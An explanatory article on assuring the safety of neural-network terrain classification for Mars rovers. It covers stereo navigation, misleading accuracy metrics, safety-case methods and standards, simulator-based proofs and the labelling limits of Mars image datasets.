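# Safety assurance of learned vision for planetary rovers, and testing with simulators when real ground truth is unavailable

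## What a rover's learned vision does, and why its answers are hard to check

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that drives across the Moon or a planet and examines it with cameras and scientific instruments. NASA has landed five on Mars: Sojourner in 1997, Spirit and Opportunity in 2004, Curiosity in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021. China's Zhurong landed there in May 2021, and China and India have also driven rovers on the Moon. Nobody can tow out a stuck rover, so engineers want onboard software that recognises dangerous ground before the wheels reach it.

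Learned vision is software that interprets camera images with a neural network, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rules for it. The network can separate sand from bedrock by how each looks. Safety assurance means collecting evidence that the software is safe enough for a stated use, and it usually begins with comparing the software's output with the right answer. Much of the difficulty in assuring a rover's vision arises because the rover team can't send someone to look at the terrain, as a carmaker can with a road.

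### How a rover drives on Mars

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs NASA's Mars rovers. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to cover that distance. *Deep Learning Obstacle Detection on a Planetary Rover* (Spee, 2025) gives the round-trip time as 10 to 45 minutes. Perseverance has a top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, according to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023). At that speed, with Mars at its average distance, the rover would travel about 63 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving a command to stop, so operators on Earth cannot steer it by joystick.

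People set the goals. Planners draw a long route on images from orbit, in which one pixel typically covers 30 to 60 centimetres of ground. They may plot the path for up to the first 30 metres of a drive themselves, using pictures from the rover's last stop. Beyond that they place waypoints, which were about 120 metres apart in the 2022 campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe; JPL gives a usual spacing of no more than 100 metres. The rover carries out the plan the next day. On 8 and 10 December 2025, a generative AI model chose the waypoints in place of people, using orbital images and slope data. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

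Between waypoints the rover finds its own way. The software for this, AutoNav, makes three-dimensional maps of the ground ahead, identifies hazards and plans a route around them, as JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) explains. It depends on stereo vision. Two cameras mounted side by side photograph the same scene, and software matches each feature in the left image with the same feature in the right one. The sideways shift between the two positions, the disparity, gives the distance:

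Z = f × B / d

Here Z is the distance to the feature, f the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B the spacing between them and d the disparity in pixels. The farther away a stone is, the less it shifts between the two images, down to almost nothing. The software combines many such distances into a cloud of points, then turns the cloud into a height map of the ground in front of the rover.

Fixed limits then separate safe ground from unsafe. In the typical limits Spee gives, the software rejects slopes steeper than 30 degrees and steps higher than the clearance under the rover's body. Perseverance uses a more refined method. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and del Sesto, 2020) describes how its software ranks candidate paths, then runs a slower safety check on the best-ranked ones until one passes. The check calculates where each wheel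 would rest and how much clearance would remain under the body. Perseverance takes roughly one pair of stereo images for every metre it drives, so its map keeps growing along the way.

### What the height map leaves out

A height map records only shape, so a sand slope and a rock slope of the same angle produce much the same map, as Spee points out, though the sand can trap a rover. Flat loose sand is even worse, because it looks like the easiest ground in view. According to Rankin and colleagues, AutoNav's terrain analysis is only geometric, so human planners must mark possible sand traps as keep-out zones. This was still the arrangement at the end of 2025. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard driving mode that avoids geometric hazards found by stereo vision and keep-out zones that people have specified.

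Geometric mapping sometimes helps a rover avoid sand by accident. Smooth sand can have too little texture for stereo matching, which leaves gaps in the map, and conservative navigation software steers around those gaps. It doesn't avoid sand in this way when stereo vision maps the sand well. During the 2022 campaign, AutoNav encountered a few small sand ripples and either avoided them for lack of data or drove over them with hardly any wheel slip.

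Spirit's final entrapment shows that the shape of the ground may not reveal a hazard. In the spring of 2009 the rover was driving south beside a low plateau called Home Plate. NASA reported the following January that its wheels had broken through a crusty surface and churned into soft sand underneath. The wheels sank more than hub deep, according to JPL's *Mars Rover Yielding New Clues While Lodged in Martian Soil*. Spirit had photographed the place in stereo on its approach, and WashU's *Sand-trapped Mars Rover makes big discovery, WUSTL researcher reports* (2009) includes a height map made from those images, with the rover straddling the edge of a small crater. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* calls the crater a subtle depression, which the map reveals once the regional slope is removed. Such a faint dip is unlikely to exceed a 30-degree limit, whatever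 software was running that day. Spirit had only five working wheels, the attempts to free it failed, and it sent its last signal in March 2010.

The case is also a warning for learned vision, because the crust hid the soft sand in the camera images as well as in the height map. A network that recognised the crust as sand would have given planners a reason to go around, but one that misclassified it as firm soil would not have helped and might have falsely reassured them.

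### What a terrain-classifying network adds

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class, such as sand or bedrock. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class from the surrounding patch of the image. It converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and outputs the class with the largest number. That number is often used as the network's confidence. *Predicting Terrain Mechanical Properties in Sight for Planetary Rovers with Semantic Clues*, a 2020 paper, argues that a rover could deal with slippery sand while still planning its path if it could tell terrains apart at a distance and infer how they bear weight and resist shearing.

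In *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration*, Chiuchiarelli, Franchini and colleagues (2024) show how a planner can use the terrain classes. Their network sorts terrain into soil, bedrock, sand and big rock, the four classes of AI4Mars, a public set of human-labelled Mars rover images. Each class has a "cost reduction" between 0 and 1, where a higher value lowers the cost assigned to crossing that terrain. They set soil at 0.8, bedrock at 0.7, sand at 0.5 and big rock at 0.0, based on the rover's build and the failures of earlier missions. They refine the resulting cost map with an estimate of roughness, then combine it with a second map, computed from slope, in a weighted sum. The system has so far driven only in simulation.

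A label is a recorded answer for an image, made by a person or a simulator. Ground truth is the correct answer, used to check a prediction. In practice, researchers use labels as ground truth, but labels can be wrong. If an annotator labels crusted sand as soil, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

### A high score can hide missed sand

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels where the prediction matches the label. Suppose an image has 900 soil pixels and 100 sand pixels, and the network classifies 60 of the sand pixels as soil.

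| | Predicted soil | Predicted sand |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled soil | 900 | 0 |
| Labelled sand | 60 | 40 |

The network classifies 940 of 1,000 pixels correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but it misses more than half the sand. A network that labeled every pixel as soil would be 90% accurate.

Intersection over union (IoU) scores each class separately. For a class c, let P be the set of pixels that the network assigns to c and L the set that the label assigns to c. Then

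IoU(c) = (pixels in both P and L) / (pixels in P or L or both)

For sand, prediction and label share 40 pixels, and together they cover 100, so the IoU is 0.40. For soil they share 900 and together cover 960, which gives 0.94. The mean intersection over union, or mIoU, is the average over the classes:

mIoU = (0.40 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.67

A perfect prediction would score 1. The 0.67 is a much better warning of errors than the 94%, and published accuracies deserve the same suspicion as that 94%. *MANTLE* (2026) mentions an earlier Mars terrain network that classified 94.9% of pixels correctly, but that figure alone doesn't show how much sand the network missed.

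However, averaging can also hide a hazard. If a model scores 0.95 on three classes and 0.40 on sand, its mIoU is 0.81, which still looks good. The poor performance on sand is only visible in the score for that class.

### Which mistakes endanger the rover

Even the sand score doesn't show which wrong label the model gave the 60 missed pixels. It is 0.40 whether the model labeled them bedrock or big rock, and the difference is large for the rover.

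Mistaking sand for bedrock or soil is dangerous because the planner then treats ground where the wheels may sink as easier to cross. In the scheme of Chiuchiarelli and colleagues, sand has a value of 0.5, and higher values mean easier ground. Mistaking sand for bedrock raises the value to 0.7, and mistaking it for soil is worse, raising it to 0.8. If sand is mistaken for big rock, the value drops to 0.0 and the rover goes around it.

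As a safeguard, the scheme multiplies each value by the network's confidence. Sand mistaken for bedrock at a confidence of 0.7 gets 0.49, about the same as correctly recognised sand at full confidence. At a confidence of 0.95, the same mistake gets 0.67. Someone therefore has to show that the network is unsure when it is wrong, because the safeguard depends on it.

Misclassifying a big rock as soil sounds just as bad, but the height map can still reveal the rock because it sticks up. If loose sand is misclassified as bedrock, there may be no second detector to catch the error, so this is the error to worry about most in a network that works alongside stereo vision.

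Errors in the cautious direction, such as mistaking bedrock for sand or sand for rock, mostly delay the rover, sometimes severely. On one day of the 2022 campaign, Perseverance stopped after 14 metres, though it covered more than 200 on most days. Its position was uncertain, so AutoNav could find no path that was sure to avoid the keep-out zones. A network that wrongly detected rocks everywhere would have the same effect. A detour can also take the rover over worse ground.

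### Three things that "no ground truth" can mean

Measuring how often a network makes the dangerous error requires the correct answers. Researchers who lack them say they have "no ground truth", a phrase that covers three different problems.

On Mars, the deepest problem is that nobody can inspect the terrain in person, for example by pushing a rod into the soil to learn whether a crust covers something soft. Experts can study the pictures, but appearances mislead them too. Maimone and colleagues report that planners expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be simple to cross, partly because it looked benign, but the wheels got very little traction there. Wheel slip reveals something about the ground, but only once the rover is driving on it, so it can't show when the software has wrongly avoided safe ground.

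A more ordinary problem is that nobody has labelled the image. An expert could perhaps mark the sand in it with confidence, but this takes time, and most driving images never reach Earth. A 200-metre drive produces over 250 megabytes of stereo images, and the rover usually sends back about one pair in five. It holds the rest in a buffer until later drives overwrite them. Operators can request particular images before then, and they do so after unusual behaviour, but they would have little reason to request an image if the vision system made a confident mistake that caused no trouble.

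Simulators remove both of these problems. A simulator builds an artificial world and renders images of it. Its makers decide which surface is sand, so it can output the class of every pixel along with the image. But it may lack the labels that a particular test requires. Oaisys, a simulator of outdoor scenes, gave Chiuchiarelli and colleagues terrain classes and depth but no roughness labels, so they derived those by building a point cloud from the depth data and fitting planes to it. Labels made this way contain any errors the derivation introduces.

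People can label an unlabelled image and can often program a simulator to produce a missing output, but neither kind of work can reveal what lies under a crust on Mars.

Simulated labels also describe only simulated images. A domain gap is a difference between two sources of images that makes a network perform differently on them. Spee notes that computer-generated datasets have perfect ground truth but do not fully capture the complexity and textures of real scenes. A domain gap can also exist between two sets of real photographs. Spee had a public set of real Mars images to train on, but still collected 364 more in the indoor test yard where the rover was to drive, because the existing images differed too much from what its camera would see there.

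Any test result therefore needs a statement of where it applies. The operating conditions are the terrain, light, camera state and driving mode that a safety claim covers. For example, Perseverance's planners already generally avoid driving when the Sun is low enough to enter the navigation cameras' field of view, because it creates artefacts in the images. A sand score measured on clean midday pictures of one crater floor is evidence about similar ground photographed under the same conditions. A dusty lens, long shadows and the next crater each need separate evidence.

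## What a safety argument for learned vision has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Regulators require one for nuclear plants and air-traffic control. For a rover's vision, the case has to connect a claim about driving, such as that the rover will stay out of loose sand, to measurements of how a network classifies pixels, and standard software certification gives little help in making that connection.

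### Why ordinary certification fits badly

An engineer can write a requirement that software reject slopes steeper than 30 degrees, point to the code that implements it, and test that code with slopes of 29 and 31 degrees. Certifying ordinary software consists largely of checking these links from requirement to code to test.

Nobody can write an explicit rule for recognising sand, because the same dune is pale at noon and dark in the evening, and looks smooth from ten metres away but grainy from one. Developers instead show the network many labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data. A reviewer gains little from reading the weights, because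 no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Omissions are also harder to spot. If the training images contain no crusted sand, the specification omits it too, and no written document records the omission.

### What the space agencies ask for

European space projects take their common standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. Its general software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, revised in April 2025 (ECSS, 2025), sets out processes for requirements, design, validation and verification. A companion, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, covers software quality. The requirements in both bind a project once its contract invokes them. But ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that developers cannot use these standards to verify machine learning for critical applications, because ECSS wrote them for deterministic control algorithms.

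The handbook is guidance and covers all space software except category A, the most critical class. ECSS notes that the space agencies have no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own, including how good a network must be. ECSS comes close to setting a pass mark when it suggests comparing a model with a group of experts, or with existing software, on the same task. It treats a score close to theirs as a sign that the model may be ready. Matching experts is a doubtful bar for terrain, because expert planners wrongly expected an easy drive up Summerland Trail.

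A binding standard on machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, may follow the handbook. By October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed it as planned or in production. ESA also has a project on verifying machine learning, and its researchers hope to extend the handbook. Vision-based navigation is one of the project's three cases.

NASA's software rules leave the same gap. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) lists NPR 7150.2 and NASA-STD-8719.13 beside the two ECSS standards as the documents for certifying safety-related software, and points out that none of the four accounts for machine learning. NASA projects must follow NPR 7150.2, which is one of the agency's procedural requirements, but it sets no pass mark for machine learning.

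NASA-STD-7009 covers the credibility of models and simulations. It matters for any simulator that renders test images of Mars, because the test results are no more credible than the simulator. Even with a fully credible simulator, the rover team would still have to decide how much sand the network may miss.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York offer a method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), for making and defending that decision. Its six stages run alongside the development of the network, and each adds a part to the safety case. Their worked example is a car that has to recognise stop signs.

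The first stage concerns the vehicle more than the network. Safety engineers start from the hazards and define what the vision component must do, and in which system and environment, without specifying the technology. For example, the car must detect a stop sign on its path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues derive such figures from how many signs a careful driver would miss, how many frames the car gets of each sign, and how much room it needs to brake. The evidence for this stage is the hazard analysis and written descriptions of the system and its environment.

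Developers then translate the requirement into something they can measure on a network. They need at least a performance requirement and a robustness requirement, which states the range of conditions under which the performance must hold. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration and damage. This score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed detections. Someone has to check the translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose vision only just meets the requirement and see whether it stays safe. The single score is a weak point because, as Paterson and colleagues note, one value can rarely define safe performance. A developer would have to show that a combined score of 0.90 guarantees the 95%.

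The third stage is about data. The images must resemble what the vehicle will see, have accurate labels, contain enough examples of each class and cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. Developers write down why they think their data requirements are sufficient, keep a log of how they made the data, and check the result. In the example, the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to find and remove the signs that British roads don't have. Covering the conditions is hard because six features with three or four settings each give 1,728 combinations, including some impossible ones.

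During training, the evidence is a log of design decisions and the reasons for them, plus results on an internal test set. Training is partly random, so a team usually ends up with several networks that all pass and must choose among them, for instance by weighing missed signs against false detections.

Verification uses images that the developers have never seen and that were collected independently of them. Paterson and colleagues want these images to be difficult, with more fog and low light than the car would normally meet. The safety case needs both the test results and reasons to believe that the test images and test computer represent real operation. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, though so far only for small networks or narrow properties.

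The guidance conflicts on whether to test with altered images. Where real pictures of a hard condition don't exist, Paterson and colleagues would alter existing ones to imitate it and use those for verification, but ECSS advises developers to keep altered images out of the test set. A rover team that followed ECSS strictly might have no test for, say, a dusty lens at sunset. It seems better to use the altered images but report their scores separately, so that readers of the safety case can discount those scores.

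The last stage is deployment of the network in the complete vehicle. The evidence has to show that the vehicle still meets its original safety requirements when the network runs with real sensors and the software that acts on its output.

### From loose sand to a limit on pixels

The same chain can be worked out for a rover. The figures below are illustrative, except for Perseverance's top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second and its rate of about one stereo pair per metre.

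The system requirement is that the rover shall not enter loose sand. No team can guarantee that, so the requirement needs to include an acceptable probability of failure. Suppose planners expect 50 dangerous patches on the rover's routes over the whole mission and accept a 5% chance that it enters at least one. If the network is the only protection, the probability that it lets the rover into any given patch must be no more than about 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

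The next quantity is braking distance. A rover this slow stops almost at once, so the distance depends mostly on how far it drives before it reacts. If it keeps driving while its software spends 30 seconds classifying an image and replanning, it covers 1.3 metres. It may travel another metre before it takes the next picture. Adding half a metre for uncertainty about its position gives a total of nearly 3 metres. If the network first recognises a dangerous patch within that distance, the rover can no longer avoid it. With pictures good enough to classify ground up to 8 metres away, the rover can photograph each patch about five times while it can still avoid it.

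The acceptable error rate for each picture depends on whether the errors repeat. If errors in the five pictures were independent, the network could miss the patch in each one with probability 0.25, since 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. But a crust that resembles firm soil from eight metres probably still resembles it from four. In the worst case, the five errors always occur together, so the probability of a miss in each picture can be at most 0.001, which is 250 times stricter. A team without evidence about repeated errors has to plan for the stricter limit.

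To turn this into pixels, the team needs the share of sand that the network assigns to a class the planner would readily drive over:

dangerous miss rate = (sand pixels classified as soil or bedrock) / (all sand pixels)

Classifying sand as big rock doesn't count as a dangerous error, because the planner routes the rover around it. This measure is close to recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. ECSS recommends recall when missed cases matter most.

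The team has to calculate the miss rate for each patch separately, because a pooled rate doesn't show whether the network missed a whole patch. Suppose a test contains ten patches of 1,000 pixels each and the network misses 1,000 pixels in total, a pooled rate of 10%. If it misses 100 pixels in every patch, the planner still receives all ten patches with some holes in them, but if it misses one entire patch, the rover drives into it.

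The requirement on the network could then read as follows. For each patch of loose sand at least half a metre wide and 3 to 8 metres ahead on the planned path, the network shall classify no more than 20% of the patch's pixels as soil or bedrock. It may exceed this limit on at most one patch in 1,000. The requirement must hold over stated ranges of Sun height, dust on the lens, slope and sand texture.

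This requirement must be paired with a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a network that classified everything as sand would pass. The rover must also place the edge of the sand correctly on its map, even where smooth sand leaves gaps in the stereo data and the software has no distance for a correctly classified pixel.

The limit of one failure in 1,000 determines how many patches the team must test. If a network passes on n randomly chosen patches without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The team therefore needs about 3,000 different patches, and five pictures of the same patch count as one. If the looser limit of one in four had been justified, eleven patches would have been enough. The 3,000 patches must also be a fair sample of the ground within the operating conditions. Including deliberately difficult images would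 bias that sample, so the team needs a separate set for them.

Several steps in the chain depend on ground truth:

| Step | Ground truth it depends on |
|---|---|
| Setting one patch in 1,000 as the limit | How many dangerous patches lie along a typical route |
| Setting the braking distance | None; engineers can measure the rover's speed, computing time and position error on Earth |
| Allowing for repeated errors | The class of the same patch in several pictures |
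| Setting 20% as the limit for one patch | None from Mars if engineers try it in simulated drives, but the simulated sand must trap wheels realistically |
| Training the network | The class of every pixel in the training images |
| Testing on 3,000 patches | The class of every pixel in the test images, from people who did not develop the network |
| Checking the deployed rover | How the ground actually bore the wheels |

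The labels a team would use for training and testing record how a patch of ground looked, but the top-level requirement is about how that ground behaves under a wheel.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, make this kind of doubt a formal part of the safety case. They call any reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Some defeaters undercut the evidence, such as crusted sand labelled as soil. Others support the opposite conclusion, such as a drive in which the rover sinks into ground the network classified as bedrock. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining doubt.

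### A safety case from space robotics

Gasperski and colleagues used defeaters in their own safety case, presented in September 2025. They work at MDA Space, which makes robots for use in orbit, and Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering firm. Their study concerns a learned model that would help operators on Earth check telemetry, the stream of measurements that a space robot sends down, for anomalies that could indicate a fault. The model does not interpret camera images or steer anything.

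Their guiding principle is that adding the model should lower the risk compared with the same system without it. They argue separately that the model's actions are bounded and that the overall risk falls. A claim of reduced risk is easier to defend than a rate of one in 1,000. A rover team could apply this principle by letting a network add keep-out zones but never remove any that people had drawn. The network's misses would then leave the rover no worse off than today, unless planners began to rely on the network and drew fewer zones themselves. Gasperski and colleagues treat operator complacency of this kind as a risk that the safety case has to address.

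The pass rates from the preliminary tests are almost no evidence about false alarms, for the same reason that a 94% pixel accuracy can hide missed sand. One method, combinatorial testing, replaces the full set of possible conditions with a smaller set in which every pair of settings, or every group of three or four, occurs at least once. The better models passed 95.6% of 441 tests covering all pairs and 96.6% of 3,970 tests covering all groups of four. But their specificity, the share of normal cases that a model correctly does not flag, was 0% in the first set and 50% in the second. These figures are consistent only if nearly every test contained an anomaly, which left very few normal cases where a false alarm could occur.

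They also made small changes to the inputs that should not have affected the answer, such as shifting a normal recording by one second. The best models failed 30 of 150 such tests, which an engineer would not have expected from the overall pass rate alone.

### Proving a property over a simulator

Tests cover only the cases that someone tried. A proof could cover every case, but only if the set of cases is precisely defined, and no one can define the set of all images that contain sand. Most proofs about vision networks therefore concern one image at a time, and show that the network's answer stays the same for every change to that image smaller than some amount ε. Such a proof is useful against camera noise but doesn't cover other images.

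Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose a way around this using a simulator. They treat the simulator as a mathematical function g. Its input is a list of scene parameters, s, and its output is an image, g(s). For a rover, s would include the position and size of each sand patch, the height of the Sun and the angle of the camera. The network is a second function, f, which turns the image into an answer, f(g(s)). The safety property then takes the form

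for every s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))) is true

where S is the set of all permitted parameter values and Φ is the condition to check. In the rover example, Φ would state that f classifies no more than 20% of any relevant sand patch as soil or bedrock. The condition is now exact, because s records where the sand is. Looking only at the image, one would have to find the sand first, which is the very problem the network is supposed to solve.

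To prove the property, engineers translate the network into a logical formula and combine it with a description of the simulator. A program called a solver then searches for parameter values that violate the condition. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every scene in S, including those never rendered. Any values it does find describe a specific scene on which the network fails. Girard-Satabin and colleagues built an open-source tool for translating networks and completed such a proof for a toy version of a self-driving car's vision.

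The effort needed for an exact proof can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and Paterson and colleagues judge that current methods cannot handle the networks used in many industrial applications. ECSS considers verification difficult for all but trivial models and recommends backing up a proof with sampled tests. In CAMUS, the verification problem also has to include the simulator, and a realistic renderer of Martian ground is itself a large program.

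The more basic objection is that the proof covers only images the simulator can make, and unlimited computing power would not change that. In the proof, "sand" means whatever pixels the simulator draws for sand. If the simulator does not model a crust over soft ground, the network can still fail at a place like the one where Spirit sank, even though the property has been proven. A rover team relying on such a proof would need separate evidence that S contains the conditions on the planned route and that g draws them accurately enough for the network to respond as it would to real photographs.

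## Tests on labelled images from Mars

To test a terrain network on real photographs, a team needs images in which people have labelled pixels by terrain class. The network classifies these images without access to the labels, and a program counts how often the network's classifications match the labels. The same network can score well in one test and badly in another, because the score also depends on which pixels people labelled and which images the team set aside for testing.

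### How volunteers and experts labelled AI4Mars

AI4Mars was the first large set of Mars images with terrain labels. It has about 35,000 images from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports about 326,000 labels. Volunteers marked the areas they judged to be soil, bedrock, sand or big rock. Roughly ten people contributed to each final label, according to *Semi-Supervised Learning for Mars Imagery Classification and Segmentation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

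People often disagree about where sand ends and soil begins. *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels* (Goh, Chen and Wilson, 2022) describes how the makers of AI4Mars handled such disagreements when labelling the Curiosity images. They merged volunteers' labels for the 16,064 training images using rules based on how much the volunteers agreed on each pixel. For the 322 test images, they required all three experts to agree on each pixel's label.

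Requiring experts to agree unanimously makes the test labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier. Experts agree most readily about a rippled dune or a clean slab of rock, and unlabelled pixels don't count towards the score. Wang and colleagues found that 44.83% of the area in AI4Mars has no label. If a network correctly classified 95% of the 550 labelled pixels in a 1,000-pixel image, but only 70% of the other 450, its published accuracy would be 95% and its real accuracy about 84%. Nobody could discover the difference from the test, because those 450 pixels are unlabelled.

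The makers also masked the rover's body and all ground more than 30 metres away. Ignoring distant ground does little harm if the planner only needs the next few metres. But Goh and colleagues treated the rover and the distant background as two extra classes, so their network's score included how well it recognised parts of the rover, which has nothing to do with terrain.

Some of the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues show rocks that volunteers labelled as sand, a patch of sand labelled as bedrock, and similar ground with different labels in different images. The sand labelled as bedrock is the worst error for a safety case, because a network that correctly identifies the sand is marked wrong.

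### Labelling only what people are sure of

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid wrong labels in *S5Mars* by leaving doubtful pixels unlabelled. A professional team labelled 6,000 colour images from Curiosity's mast camera, marking only the areas it felt confident about, which made up 48.9% of all pixels. Each image took about 30 minutes to label, or about 3,000 hours in total, and was inspected in more than two rounds. The nine classes are soil, sand, bedrock, rock, sky, distant ridges, the rover, its tracks and the holes it made while sampling.

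A low score on S5Mars is therefore more likely to result from errors by the network than from errors in the labels. A high score applies only to the half of the ground that trained people found easy to name. AI4Mars leaves out almost as much ground, but its volunteers labelled less consistently, so its scores reflect their errors as well as the network's. A rover has to act on all the ground in front of it, including the mixed ground that both sets leave out.

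Zhang and colleagues define sand as granular material that flows more easily than soil and usually has ridges. An annotator can see ridges in a photograph but has to guess how easily the material flows. More careful labelling doesn't solve this problem, because human labels record what people agree a picture shows. Ten people or three experts looking at the same picture have no more information about the ground's bearing strength than one person does.

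Labellers may find it hard to agree even on what looks like sand and what looks like soil. Zhang and colleagues list the two among the pairs of classes that are easily confused, and Wang and colleagues note that they look alike. A safety case needs reliable labels for this pair because mistaking sand for soil is dangerous.

### What the best networks score

*nnMNet* (Lee and Chen, August 2026) reports the best recent result on real images, an mIoU of 0.882 on MarsScapes, a set of Curiosity images that people labelled using a semi-automatic tool. The network also scored 0.866 and 0.833 on two synthetic sets, which imitate the views from the Zhurong rover and a helicopter. On MarsScapes, the IoU was 0.860 for sand and 0.843 for big rock, so the average doesn't hide a very weak class here.

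With an IoU of 0.860 for sand, the network could have missed anywhere from none of the sand pixels (if every error was a false alarm) to 14% of them (if every error was a miss). The IoU is pooled over the test set, so it also doesn't show whether the network missed any whole patches of sand.

The table puts this result beside the best ones from two older papers. It isn't a ranking.

| Result | Training images | Test images | Classes in the average | mIoU |
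|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chen on MarsScapes | 13,002 | 3,608 | 9, including sky, rover and unlabelled | 0.882 |
| Zhang and colleagues on S5Mars | 5,000 | 800, with a similar mix of classes | 9, including sky and rover | 0.802 |
| Wang and colleagues on AI4Mars | First 60% by date, including validation | Last 40% by date | 4 terrain classes | 0.703 |

The difference between 0.703 and 0.882 is not evidence that networks improved, because the images, labels and classes all differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues' average includes IoUs of 0.956 for sky and 0.942 for ridges, classes that are of little use for steering around sand. The average over soil, sand, bedrock and rock is 0.714, mostly because the IoU for rock is only 0.229. Rocks appear in most of the images but cover little area.

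Even the same network can get different scores on the same dataset. Lee and Chen use nnUNet, a standard network from medical imaging, as a baseline, and it scores 0.732 on MarsScapes in one comparison and 0.870 in another. They trained for fewer rounds in some experiments, which may explain part of the gap. The gap of 0.138 is about fifteen times nnMNet's lead of 0.009 over the next-best network on that dataset.

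The results for S5Mars differ even more. Lee and Chen's nnUNet scored only 0.497, and 0.377 for sand, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.750 from an ordinary network trained on the labelled pixels alone. The gap may come from how unlabelled pixels were scored. Suppose an image contains 200 pixels of soil, but people labelled only 100 of them. A network that finds all 200 has a soil IoU of 1 if the program ignores unlabelled pixels. If the program counts them as "not soil", the 100 correct but unlabelled pixels are scored as errors, and the IoU drops to 100 / 200 = 0.5.

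Lee and Chen left S5Mars out of their benchmark because of the low scores and the ambiguous and missing labels they saw in its images. They left out AI4Mars because its images are greyscale. Cleaner labels make it easier to compare two network designs, but choosing test sets partly by an existing network's scores also tends to remove difficult terrain. A safety case should keep that terrain in, with better labels if necessary.

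In 2022, Goh and colleagues took a network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs and trained it on just 161 labelled Curiosity images, 1% of the training set. It classified 91.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 81.9% for the same design without the earlier training. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a mission might need far fewer labels for training than people had assumed. It did not reduce the number needed for testing. Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare classes such as big rocks, which appear in only two of the 322 test images.

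### Later terrain and other rovers

A rover often photographs the same scene several times, and pictures taken a metre apart show much of the same ground. If a team shuffles all its images before dividing them, near-copies end up in both the training set and the test set. The network then scores well on images that nearly match those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues divided S5Mars so that each part had a similar mix of classes, which doesn't keep near-copies of training images out of the test set.

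Wang and colleagues split AI4Mars by date. They trained on images up to sol 1486 (a sol is a Martian day) and tested on sols 1487 to 2579, as a mission would have to do. Sand rose from about 10% of the labelled area in the earlier period to 16% in the later one, while soil fell from 45% to 26%. Their baseline network had an mIoU of 0.662 and their improved one 0.703. The improved network classified 94.0% of pixels correctly, but the average of its accuracies for the four classes was 75.7%.

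Zhang and colleagues later reported 0.747 on AI4Mars, compared with the earlier 0.703. They used an easier split, a different network and a different training method, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate how much the later terrain lowers the score.

*MANTLE* reports a cleaner comparison, though only for boulders. Its network was trained on Curiosity images up to sol 2302 and reached an IoU of 0.753 on validation images from that period. On 53 images from sol 2305 onwards, it reached 0.735. The small drop is encouraging, and in most of the lowest-scoring images the network did poorly on pebbles that don't endanger a rover. But the two periods are only three sols apart, so the first test images may show ground close to that in the last training images. The result also may not carry over to sand, which lacks the edges and shadows that boulders have.

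None of these tests used images from a rover or landing site that was absent from the network's training data. MarsScapes and S5Mars contain only Curiosity images, all from Gale Crater. The labelled area in Wang and colleagues' split matches the Curiosity part of AI4Mars, so their results very probably come from Gale Crater too.

*Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 Mars datasets in a common format. It keeps 1,064 labelled images from Spirit and Opportunity separate from 4,134 labelled images from Curiosity, with the same number of classes in each group. This makes the missing test easier to run, because a team could train a model on one group and test it on the other. The Spirit and Opportunity images are greyscale and the Curiosity images are in colour, so a low score might reflect the change of camera more than the change of terrain. Converting the Curiosity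 images to greyscale first would remove part of that doubt.

### Labels from wheels, depth and orbit

Wheel slip comes closest to measuring what the top-level safety requirement is about. Chiu and colleagues collected driving data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's mission, covering 45 kilometres and 43,000 images. The rover estimates its movement both from the turning of its wheels and from changes between camera images. Slip is the difference between the two:

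slip = |wheel estimate of position − visual estimate of position| / distance by the wheels

If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 metre but the images show that the rover moved 0.7 metres, the slip is 0.3. Chiu and colleagues then project the wheel tracks back into the picture the rover took before driving there. They label each pixel under the tracks with the slip the rover measured at that spot, so nobody has to decide whether the ground is sand or soil.

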